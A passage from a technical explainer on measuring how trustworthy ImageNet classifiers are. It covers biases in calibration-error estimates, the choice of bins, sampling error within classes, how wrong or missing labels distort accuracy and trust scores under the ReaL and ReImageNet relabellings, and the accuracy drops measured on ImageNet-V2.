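Such a rise may be due to chance, because the upward bias also grows with the number of bins. With s = 0.35, a perfectly calibrated network tested on 25,000 images would have an apparent root-mean-square error of 0.009 with 15 bins and 0.022 with 100. Only an increase larger than chance would produce is evidence of hidden miscalibration.

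### Measuring the bias with simulated networks

The two biases work against each other, and nobody can observe which one dominates in a real network because its true calibration error is unknown. Roelofs and colleagues therefore simulated networks whose true error they could calculate. They started from the published outputs of ten networks, eight trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and two, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, on ImageNet. For each network they fitted one curve for how often each confidence occurs and another for the probability that an answer with that confidence is right. Together the two curves determine the true calibration error, and the researchers could use them to generate any number of artificial answers. They generated 1,000 artificial test sets of each size and calculated the bias as the average estimate minus the true error.

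The simulated outputs only approximated the real ones. Using root-mean-square calibration error throughout, they measured 6.85% on the real outputs of ResNet-152 and 9.26% on the simulated ones. For DenseNet-161 the figures were closer, at 6.15% and 6.87%. The difference for ResNet-152 is about as large as the bias expected on a few thousand images, so its simulated curves are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its exact size.

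The standard estimate was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. An appendix shows the same pattern for ResNet-152 on ImageNet, in a plot of bias against sample size and number of bins. The variation between samples shrank as the samples grew but did not clearly depend on the number of bins.

Equal-mass bins had consistently less bias than equal-width bins. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet than on the CIFAR collections, where confidences are more concentrated near 1. Every estimator was most biased when the network was well calibrated. With perfect calibration and 5,000 images, the standard estimate could be off by 2%, which agrees with the 1.9% approximated above for the root-mean-square version. With 200 images, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences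 were distributed.

Roelofs and colleagues also used simulations to find how large a sample must be to show that a network is miscalibrated at all. With a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated network, detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10%. A sample of 2,500 falls between these two sizes. The simulations used confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the numbers are only a rough guide to ImageNet.

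### Corrected estimates

Meteorologists published a correction for the upward bias in 2012. Chance inflates the squared gap in a bin by an amount that can be estimated from the data, so they subtract it:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2-\frac{\text{acc}(b)\,(1-\text{acc}(b))}{n_b-1}\right]$$

In a bin of 167 answers with a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.82, the squared gap is 0.00090, and subtracting the correction of 0.00089 leaves almost nothing. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 3 points in a bin this size. With 3,333 answers, the correction would be only 0.00004, and nearly all of the squared gap would count as miscalibration.

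Kumar and colleagues proved that this debiased estimate needs far fewer images. For a given relative precision, the number of images grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins as it does without the correction. Going from 15 bins to 60 would then take about twice as many images instead of four times as many.

The ordinary ECE has no such simple formula because it uses absolute values, so Kumar and colleagues estimate its bias by simulation. They simulate new accuracies for each bin, centred on the observed ones, measure how much the extra noise raises the ECE, and subtract that rise from the original estimate. They tested the method on ImageNet with VGG16, treating the ECE on 47,000 validation images as the truth and drawing smaller samples from them. The corrected estimates were much closer to the truth than the standard ones,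 especially with few images or 100 bins. They describe the method as a heuristic, with no proof of how well it works in general.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed another method, the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It assumes that more confident answers are right at least as often as less confident ones, so it treats any dip in accuracy from one bin to the next as noise. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until a dip appears. Suppose three bins have accuracies of 0.45, 0.69 and 0.92, while four have 0.40, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.95. The third of the four bins is less accurate than the second, so the method computes the calibration error with three bins.

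In the simulations based on real networks, the sweep had about 30% less bias on average than the debiased estimate. For perfectly calibrated networks, the debiased estimate had less bias, because the best number of bins was four or fewer and the sweep chose too many. The debiased estimate is therefore the more natural choice for recalibrated networks, and the sweep for networks straight from training.

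The choice of estimate can change which recalibration method a developer picks. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten networks: temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. They used their fitted curves to determine which method gave the lowest true error. A developer who relied on the standard estimate would have picked the right method for only three of the ten networks, compared with seven for the sweep. All of these successes were on the CIFAR collections, and both estimates would have led to the wrong method for both ImageNet networks. The experiment is good evidence that the standard estimate can mislead, but it doesn't show that the sweep would solve the problem on ImageNet.

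A debiased estimate is still uncertain and doesn't by itself show whether a small remaining error is real. *T-Cal* (2022) compared debiased estimates with the results of a statistical test of calibration, including for ImageNet networks, and found no clear relation between them. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds on the debiased estimate to give a range instead of a single value.

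### The best number of bins

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound both biases for a calibration error measured with B bins and n images. If a network's true accuracy changes smoothly with its confidence, the bias from wide bins is at most proportional to 1/B, and the bias from chance is at most proportional to √(B/n). The sum of the two bounds is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n, and it then shrinks only in proportion to 1/∛n.

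The rule gives how fast the number of bins should grow with the number of images, but not the exact number of bins, because the constant depends on how quickly accuracy changes with confidence. Going from 2,500 images to 50,000 requires 2.7 times as many bins, for example 41 instead of 15. It also reduces the upper bound on the bias by a factor of 2.7, while the sampling error of an ordinary average falls by a factor of 4.5. Futami and Fujisawa show that this slower improvement is a basic limitation of binning, not of their proof. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for the root-mean-square version, whose bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of images.

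The best number of bins also depends on the purpose. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) looks for the largest number of bins with which a test can still detect miscalibration of a given size. In an example with 5,000 observations and an error that swings rapidly between too high and too low, the limit is 303 bins, far more than the usual 15. With fewer than about 50 bins, the swings would largely cancel within each bin and the test would miss them. The limit is proportional to the square of the number of observations and the fourth power of the error, so testing for an error half as large divides the limit by 16. The theory covers forecasts of continuous quantities, and its numbers don't apply directly to an image classifier's confidence.

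There is still no standard choice of bins. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes finding the best bins for a particular dataset and classifier as an open problem. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a second model to predict, from the classifier's probabilities, how often the classifier is right, and testing the result on separate data. For the ordinary ECE, the second model only has to identify whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident on each answer. When it gets this wrong, the estimate becomes less accurate in proportion to the size of the calibration error there, so mistakes about nearly calibrated answers have little effect.

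### Calibration within a class

Errors can also cancel between classes. A network might be overconfident about hammers and underconfident about teapots, and still have a low ECE. Nixon and colleagues therefore recommend computing the error for each class separately and averaging the results. On ImageNet, a network with an ECE of 0.067 had a class-by-class error of 0.224. Histogram binning reduced the ECE to 0.015 but the class-by-class error only to 0.181.

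Much of that 0.181 could be chance. A class has only 50 validation images, and if they were spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin would hold three or four. The approximation then gives an apparent error of about 0.15 even for a perfectly calibrated network. The comparison supports the idea that errors cancel between classes, but it can't show how large those errors are.

Even the much larger training set does not solve the problem for individual classes. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) computed calibration errors on all 1,281,167 training images using between 8 and 1,024 bins, and the errors were fairly stable. For each individual class it examined, with roughly 1,300 images, the errors varied enormously with the number of bins. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) suggests that varying the number of bins is perhaps the simplest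 way to gauge this uncertainty.

### Accuracy and trust within a class

Fifty images are also too few to measure accuracy precisely, even though accuracy needs no bins. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50), or 6.1 points, and the 95% margin is 12 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,800 images of the class, more than the training set has for that class. The 50 images are all the validation images in the class, so the margin applies to accuracy on new pictures of the same kind. If Wong and colleagues had only two or three images per class, none of their single-class results would be very reliable.

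The average trust for a class is hardly more precise. For "pop bottle", the four networks' averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Suppose that trust scores within the class have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between networks. With 50 images, the gap between the highest and lowest averages of four equally good networks would be 0.06 on average, and would exceed 0.11 one time in twenty. The observed gap of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Wong and colleagues also found it hard to judge which network was more trustworthy for this class, because the individual scores varied so much.

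The density curves divide the same few images more finely. Their smoothing width of 0.5/√N is about 0.07 for 50 images, and a stretch of that width holds three or four images on average. Even if the scores were spread evenly, more than a quarter of such stretches would hold at most one image or at least six, and the curve would show dips and peaks there. The two peaks in ResNet-50's wrong answers for "monitor" may be real, as may the contrast between MobileNet-V2's and ShuffleNet-V2's curves for "hammer", but the curves alone aren't enough to establish either. For each network, the share of the 50 images that falls in the middle of the scale has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

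The trust matrix divides the sample even more finely, with one cell for every pair of label and answer. ResNet-50 was wrong on 24.4% of the 2,500 images, or about 610. With 50 classes, the matrix has 2,450 cells off the diagonal, or about four for every wrong answer. With 1,000 classes, it would have about 1,600 for every wrong answer. Mistakes between similar objects will put several images in some of these cells, but most must be empty, and many others hold only one image.

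Hryniowski and colleagues nevertheless drew conclusions from individual cells. They marked "street sign" and "switch" as a pair that ResNet-50 confuses with too much confidence, and "table lamp" and "cellphone" as such a pair for MobileNet-V2. These objects don't look much alike, so the cells may well represent one or two odd pictures. Among 610 wrong answers, a few will have very high confidence even if the network is well calibrated, and any that is alone in its cell will show up as a dark square. The researchers' advice implies collecting more pictures of street signs and switches, but this might not fix anything.

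Their broader comparison of the two matrices is more reliable because it pools all the mistakes. MobileNet-V2's wrong answers had an average trust of 0.507, compared with 0.435 for ResNet-50's. If the images were drawn independently, the margin of error on this 0.072 gap is at most 0.053, which assumes the largest possible standard deviations.

### The worst-looking of many classes

Researchers usually choose which classes to discuss after seeing all the scores. They pick the highest and lowest, which chance tends to exaggerate. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of exactly 75% on each of 50 classes. With 50 images per class, the worst class will score about 61% on average and the best about 89%. With 1,000 classes, the worst will score about 55%. A report that called the worst class a weakness of the network would be wrong, because the scores differ only by chance.

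Some classes really are harder than others, so the class with the lowest score is usually both hard and scored too low by chance. If true accuracies average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, chance adds error with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and true differences account for about 73% of the variance in observed accuracy. A class that scores 45% is 30 points below average, but its expected accuracy on new images is about 53%, only 22 points below average.

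Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same effect in tests of whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. They showed that many common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average. In one real dataset, the differences were statistically significant by the usual measures but not after correction. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a simple correction for the variance between groups, which also works for image classes:

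$$\text{corrected variance}=\text{observed variance}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}SE_k^2$$

Here K is the number of classes and SE_k is the standard error of the result for class k. In the example above, the observed accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 11.7 points, and the correction would bring it back to 10. The debiased calibration error likewise subtracts the part of a squared gap that chance would produce.

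Selection affects the "hammer" result most directly, because Wong and colleagues discuss this class on the grounds that the four networks' scores differ most there. ResNet-50's overall accuracy is 6.9 points higher than MobileNet-V2's. Even if its true lead were the same in every class, the largest measured lead among 50 classes would average about 19 points, assuming that exactly one of the two networks is right on 15% of images. ResNet-50 is probably better at hammers, since it is better in general, but its measured lead there is likely to be exaggerated.

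The low trust for "screen" and "monitor" is more credible because all four networks share it, so a quirk in the training of one network can't explain it. Agreement is weaker protection against an unlucky choice of images, since all four networks were tested on the same ones. If their scores have a correlation of 0.6, averaging them reduces the margin of error for a class only from 12 points to about 10. But the two labels also overlap in meaning, which is a reason to expect low trust with any set of images. The fairly high trust for "teapot" is credible too, since all four networks did well on it, but the sample is too small to rank them within that class. For all three classes, the sample can show roughly whether the class is easy or difficult, but the exact scores would probably change with another 50 images.

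## Wrong and missing labels counted as confident mistakes

All the scores described so far treat the recorded label as correct. If a picture of a school bus has the label "passenger car", a network that answers "school bus" with a confidence of 0.95 gets a question-answer trust of 0.05, while one that answers "passenger car" just as confidently gets 0.95. Label errors like this are common in the validation set, and unlike sampling error, their effect on the scores doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

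### How a label can be wrong

The school bus is a real example from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), which traces such errors to the original workers judging one label at a time. "Passenger car" looks plausible until someone offers "school bus" as an alternative.

Some classes have unreliable labels throughout. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, describe "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. The class contains striped house cats, small South American wildcats and tigers, although tigers have their own class. In their test, a vision-language model classified 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. Wild animals are especially likely to be mislabeled because few people can tell the species apart. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs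 in the Data*, had ecologists check the 269 classes of wild animals. Over 12% of the images had a wrong label, and in some classes over 90% did.

Other labels are correct but incomplete. One picture labelled "mouse" (a computer mouse) also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. A network that predicts "desk" is marked wrong even though the picture shows one.

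A picture may also show nothing from the 1,000 classes. The class "black-footed ferret" is meant for an endangered wild species, but almost all its images show domestic ferrets, which have no class. Relabellers can mark these images as invalid or rename the class "domestic ferret", as the Czech group did. The number of images with no valid class therefore depends partly on such decisions.

Finally, the classes themselves overlap. Every bathtub is also a "tub", and a space bar is part of a keyboard. "Laptop" and "notebook" now mean the same thing. "Sunglass" originally meant a lens for starting fires, but the images in that class show sunglasses, which have a second class of their own. If two classes are equally common and their pictures are indistinguishable, a network that always picks one of the two is right half the time. Its expected trust at a confidence of c is then

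$$0.5\,c+0.5\,(1-c)=0.5$$

The result is the same at any confidence, so the trust score for such a pair doesn't measure how well the network's confidence matches whether its answers are correct.

Wrong or missing labels may partly explain why "screen" and "monitor" had very low trust in the Waterloo study. Kisel and colleagues called the distinction questionable in 2024, but the 12 pairs they treated as equivalent in their 2026 study of language models do not include it. ReImageNet, the group's new set of labels for the whole validation set, has its own list of equivalent classes, which the group updates, but this pair is probably not on that list either. Volkov and colleagues use a picture of an old computer display as an example of an object that needs both labels, because not every CRT screen is a monitor. A network that answers "monitor" for an image labelled "screen" is therefore right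 under ReImageNet only if the annotators also recorded a monitor in that picture.

### The relabellings of 2020 to 2022

Beyer and colleagues produced ReaL ("reassessed labels"), the first new labels for the full validation set. They had six classifiers propose classes for each image, 7.4 on average. They kept the original label when all six classifiers agreed with it, which left 24,889 images to check. Five people judged each remaining proposal, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater's answer. This process gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. No proposed class was accepted for the other 3,163 images.

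In 2020 two other groups relabelled parts of the set: Shankar and others did 20,000 images, and Tsipras and others 10,000. Northcutt and others (2021) used a classifier's disagreement with the labels to find suspicious images, then had people check 5,440 of them. For about a quarter of those, the correct label was a single different class. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models. Nearly half were not mistakes, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

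The corrections often conflict. In 2024 Kisel and colleagues found that more than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images. Images on which all the reviewers gave identical labels made up only 33% of the set. The studies also differ in how often they found several valid classes, according to figures that Volkov and colleagues collected:

| Relabelling | Images covered | Share with several valid classes |
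|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 50,000 | 14.9% |
| Shankar and others | 20,000 | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and others | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Northcutt and others | 5,440, chosen as suspicious | 11.0% |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 50,000 | 33.3% |

### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues concluded that the earlier projects had inherited ImageNet's confused class definitions. For ReImageNet they trained seven annotators in house and let them revise the definitions. They sorted the classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that an annotator had only about ten to keep in mind at a time. Before labelling a group, the annotator looked through its images, consulted references such as Wikipedia and iNaturalist, and wrote a working definition of each class. Annotators took difficult cases to a group chat.

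The annotators then drew a box around each object from the 1,000 classes and named it. At first they tried to box every such object, but some were only a few dozen pixels wide and the result depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to objects that stand out on first viewing. Software suggested up to five boxes and showed the 20 classes that a vision-language model ranked most likely. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to check that their work was consistent. In a second round, still under way, the annotators review their labels next to suggestions from multimodal language models.

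| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid class, not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid classes, not including the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong for 6,036 images, or about 12%, which is the sum of the second, fourth and fifth rows. These numbers may still change. According to the dataset's description page, *ReImageNet*, 4.7% of images had no valid class in the May 2026 version, compared with 3.8% now.

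Volkov and colleagues scored ten classifiers on the 48,114 images that have a valid class. They counted an answer as right if it matched any of the image's new labels. The table shows six of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Type | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
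| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | vision-language model | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

Supervised classifiers, which learn from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2 points.

### Why supervised classifiers gain so little

Supervised classifiers have learned to repeat the labels, including many of the wrong ones. The clearest evidence comes from the group's earlier relabelling of 625 classes, which included 2,972 images that show a valid class but not the one in the original label. Kisel and colleagues report how often each model was right by the old labels, by the new ones and by both. An answer that is right only by the old labels repeats a class that the annotators did not find in the picture, so subtracting the rate for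 both from the rate for the old labels gives the share of repeated errors.

| Classifier | Repeats the rejected label | Names a class in the new labels | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% | 11% |

EVA-02's accuracy on the 625 classes fell only from 90.13% to 90.04%, but 5.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 5.7% from wrong to right. For GPT-4o the figures were 3.6% and 9.6%, so its accuracy rose by 6 points.

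A network can learn the validation set's label errors from the training set, because the images in both came from similar searches. If enough tigers in the training set are labeled "tiger cat", the network learns to give some tigers that label. The language models also give the rejected labels, though less often, so training on ImageNet can't be the whole explanation. Some pictured objects probably resemble the class in the old label, and some new labels are probably wrong.

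Supervised networks also learn which of several objects in an image the label is likely to name. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a classifier would match the original label if it picked at random from the valid classes in each image. For "desktop computer", which usually appears with a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, it would match 29.9% of the time. VGG16, a network from 2014, matched it 60.0% of the time, and Noisy Student, a much more accurate network, matched it 71.1% of the time. The pictures alone give little reason to prefer "desktop computer" to "monitor", so the networks must have learned patterns in how the images were labelled. The researchers concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such patterns.

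### How many of a network's mistakes are label errors

When a network disagrees with a label, either may be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026; not the Guo who introduced temperature scaling) counted how often the label is wrong. The study ran 103 public classifiers on the validation set and compared their mistakes with ReImageNet. It set aside the 2% of images the annotators were unsure about, and counted a label as correct if its class, or an equivalent one, was anywhere in the picture. By this standard, 11.1% of all labels are wrong.

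A single ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label. The proportion is higher among images that more classifiers get wrong. There are 1,892 images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the main analysis get wrong. Of the 1,833 with a decided annotation, 61% have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of one object.

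Label errors matter to anyone who studies a network's worst mistakes. Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label. In the lowest-ranked group, which was the same size as the group that all 66 get wrong, 58% of the images had a wrong label. A list of the answers with the lowest question-answer trust would probably contain many label errors too, because trust is lowest when the network confidently rejects the recorded label.

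### What this does to a trust score

Applied to the ResNet-50 of the Waterloo study, which was wrong on 24.4% of its images, Guo's rates give a rough picture. About 7% of all images would be "mistakes" on a wrong label (28% of 24.4%). The remaining 4% or so of images with a wrong label would be "correct" answers that repeat it. The next table applies this to 1,000 images, with three further assumptions:

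- 31% of wrong labels belong to images with no valid class, as in ReImageNet, whether or not the network repeats the label.
- Of the other "mistakes" on wrong labels, 60% were really right. For GPT-4o the figure is 61% and for EVA-02 72%, but it is not known for ResNet-50.
- The network names a valid object other than the labelled one in 30 images with a correct label. This number is only a guess.

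| Label | Answer | Images | By the original label | By the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | matches the label | 713 | right | right |
| correct | names another object shown | 30 | wrong | right, if any object counts |
| correct | names nothing shown | 146 | wrong | wrong |
| wrong | repeats the label | 30 | right | wrong |
| wrong | names an object shown | 28 | wrong | right |
| wrong | names nothing shown | 19 | wrong | wrong |
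| no valid class | any | 34 | 13 right, 21 wrong | cannot be right |

Correcting the wrong labels turns 30 right answers into mistakes and 28 mistakes into right answers. If the network's confidence was 0.7 in all of them, trust falls by 0.4 for each image in the first group and rises by 0.4 for each image in the second. The average over 1,000 images falls by less than 0.001.

The cancellation depends on the network being equally confident in the repeated errors and the others. Suppose its confidence was 0.887 in the 30 repeated errors, which is its average for right answers, and 0.565 in the 28 others, its average for wrong answers. The NetTrustScore would then fall by 0.020, twice the gap between MobileNet-V1 and ShuffleNet-V2. If its confidence was instead 0.6 in the repeated errors and 0.9 in the others, the score would rise by 0.016. The second case would fit a network that recognises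 the school bus easily and repeats only errors it has partly learned.

Correcting the labels changes the list of confident mistakes even when the average stays the same. Suppose that 50 of the marked mistakes have a confidence above 0.8, as do half of the answers in each of the two groups. Correcting the labels removes 14 answers from the list and adds 15, for a total of 51. A report that gave only the number of confident mistakes would look almost unchanged, but a developer who had worked through the original 50 would have tried to fix 14 correct answers and overlooked 15 real mistakes. The expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUROC would not reveal such a swap either, because they too depend only on how confident each answer was and whether it counted as right.

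By the same figures, wrong labels alone don't explain away the network's overconfidence. At least 4.3 points of its 75.6% accuracy come from repeating errors in the labels. Its true accuracy would be 71.3% if every answer marked wrong on a mislabeled image really was wrong, and 78.1% if all of those answers were right. Its average confidence was 80.8%, so it would be overconfident by 2.7 to 9.5 points, compared with 5.2 by the original labels. Also counting answers that name other visible objects as right could explain the overconfidence, since the 30 answers of that kind would add up to 3 points of accuracy.

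These rates are averages over all 1,000 classes, but the Waterloo sample seems to consist mostly of household objects. Desks and kitchens are crowded, so a larger share of the sample's pictures may well have several valid classes, while errors over animal species would be absent.

### Images with no valid class

If an image shows none of the 1,000 classes, no answer can be right, but an answer that matches the original label is still scored as correct. The published accuracies with and without these images imply that EVA-02 gives the original label for about 75% of them and GPT-5.4 for about 40%.

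Volkov and colleagues leave such images out. Kisel and colleagues, in the earlier study of 625 classes, counted every answer to them as correct, which could explain part of the gains they reported. In the example of 1,000 images, if only the 30 answers that name another object still count as wrong, accuracy is 76.7% without these images. It is 77.5% if every answer to them counts as right and 74.1% if every answer counts as wrong. How these images are treated therefore changes average overconfidence by up to 3.4 points. Apart from MobileNet-V1, no two networks that Wong and colleagues compared differ by that much.

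When an image fits none of the network's classes, counting every answer as right is the worst choice for a test of trust, because the trust score then rises with the network's confidence. In use, a classifier will be shown many objects it has no class for, and people want its confidence on them to be low. Reporting the average confidence on these images separately is more informative, since a lower value is always better.

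### Why more images don't help

A larger sample drawn in the same way has the same share of wrong labels. The table combines the standard error for an accuracy of 75.6% with an assumed one-point shift in measured accuracy from wrong labels, about the same as the shift for EfficientNetV2-XL.

| Images | Standard error | Shift from wrong labels | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.86 points | 1 point | 1.32 points |
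| 50,000 | 0.19 points | 1 point | 1.02 points |

With 20 times as many images, the standard error falls by more than three quarters, but the typical total error falls by less than one quarter. The confidence interval also becomes more misleading. On 2,500 images, the 95% margin of 1.7 points is wide enough to cover the shift, but on 50,000 images it is only 0.4 points, which is too narrow.

A paired comparison cancels the effect of label errors only if they affect both networks equally. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 18.8 points on the original labels and by 13.7 on the new ones. Even between two supervised networks, EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2-XL, the lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 3.2. That 1.1-point change is larger than the half-point leads that recent papers use to support new designs.

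### Doubts about the new labels

ReImageNet and ReaL, the two relabellings of the full validation set, agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images that Guo compared. They would agree on about 77% even if their judgments were unrelated, because both accept most of the original labels. Both reject the original label for 3,008 images, only ReImageNet does for 2,402, and only ReaL does for 4,448. ReaL rejects more labels mainly because its raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the images.

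Guo's main result holds with either ReaL's or ReImageNet's labels. Of the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong, 69% have a wrong label according to ReaL and 61% according to ReImageNet. But the two sets of labels often differ on whether a particular confident answer was a mistake.

Annotators in both projects also saw suggestions from models, which could have pulled the labels towards the models' answers. Kisel and colleagues had their annotators re-examine the images whose original label the annotators had rejected, this time with anonymous suggestions from GPT-4o and another model in random order. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time, either in place of their own or alongside it. GPT-4o's accuracy on all the re-examined images rose from 34% to 55%. The researchers see this as proof that even trained annotators make many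 errors, but the influence of the suggestions could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Labels from a specialist, however, also support the view that supervised networks gain less from corrected labels because they have learned the errors, although these labels cover only a small and unusually difficult set of images. An expert relabelled the images of four weasel-like animals and found that 47 of the 159 in the test had a wrong label. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 20 points and EVA-02's by only 7.

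The third doubt is about scoring, because an answer has more chances to be right if an image has three valid labels instead of one. Accuracy on the new labels therefore isn't directly comparable with older results. In practice the effect seems modest. EVA-02 is right on 91.5% of images with one label, 90.7% of those with two and 92.3% of those with six or more, probably because crowded scenes are also harder to classify. Volkov and colleagues also offer a stricter test of 38,628 cropped pictures that each contain exactly one labelled object. SigLIP 2 beats EVA-02 on these, by 78.9% to 77.8%. But cropping also removes some of the background, and supervised networks are trained on whole pictures.

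Generous scoring causes a deeper problem for calibration because it changes what the confidence should mean. Suppose a picture shows a desk, a keyboard and a monitor, and each is equally likely to be the assigned label. A network that gives each a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated for predicting that label. If any of the three answers counts as right, the network is always right with a confidence of 33%, so it appears underconfident by 67 percentage points. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so a softmax network can't report high confidence in all three. A calibration error computed with several valid labels per image therefore partly measures the difference between the task the network was trained on, predicting the one assigned label, and the task it is scored on, naming any valid label.

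### Correcting a score for imperfect labels

If researchers know how often the labels misjudge an answer, they can correct for it without relabelling everything. Take the answers in one confidence bin. Let m be the share that the labels mark as right, u the share of truly right answers that they mark as wrong, and v the share of truly wrong answers that they mark as right. If a is the true accuracy, then

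$$m=a(1-u)+(1-a)v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{m-v}{1-u-v}$$

Guo used a correction of this form for a volunteer who checked labels in a collection of difficult images. On control images, the volunteer never rejected a correct label but missed 4 of 14 wrong ones. The volunteer had found wrong labels on 41% of the images in the collection, and the correction raised this to 57%. Because there were so few control images, the corrected estimate had a wide range, from 40% to 90%.

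For calibration, the correction has to work separately in each bin. In the example of 1,000 images, u is about 4% and v about 13% if answers that name another object still count as wrong. With these rates, a bin with a mean confidence of 0.85 and a marked accuracy of 0.82 would have a true accuracy of 0.83, so the network would be overconfident by 2 points instead of 3. If u were 8%, the true accuracy would be 0.87 and the network would be underconfident.

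The correction assumes that u and v are known separately for each network and confidence bin. At very high confidence, a good network makes few real mistakes, and a large share of those may repeat wrong labels, so v could be far higher than 13%. The rates also differ between networks. EVA-02, for example, repeats wrong labels twice as often as Qwen3-VL.

Error rates measured on one set of images may also not apply to another. Guo had two AI models judge labels and measured the models' error rates on four sets of ImageNet images. The study then used each set of rates to estimate the share of wrong labels in a sample for which ReImageNet gave 32.4%. Rates from random images gave 32.4%, and rates from the sample itself gave 32.5%. Rates from the other two sets, whose images were selected because classifiers fail on them, gave 5.8% and 14.1%. A confidence bin is also a selected set of images,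 so the safest way to find the error rates that apply to it is to relabel some of its images.

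## Whether the results hold for other images

Better labels improve a classifier's score on the validation images, but people who ask whether a classifier deserves trust usually have other images in mind. They may mean new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, different kinds of image such as sketches or blurred photographs, or the images the classifier will receive in use. Each of these is a separate claim, because a result that holds for one group of images may not hold for another.

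### New photographs collected in the same way

Recht and colleagues tested the first claim by building a new test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same years as ImageNet's. Workers on Mechanical Turk then sorted the candidates, much as they had for ImageNet. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it as showing the class is its selection frequency. The workers also judged original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they chose ten new images with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the validation images, for 10,000 in all.

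Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average, but the networks stayed in almost the same order:

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ImageNet-V2 | Rank, original | Rank, ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
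| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The changes at the top are no surprise, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about 0.9 points and the leading networks were closer together than that. A straight line describes the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\%$$

For ResNet-50, with 76.13% on the validation set, the line predicts 64.3%.

The size of the drop depended heavily on how the researchers chose among the candidates. They also built two other sets from the same Flickr pool, with stricter rules:

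| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the validation set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

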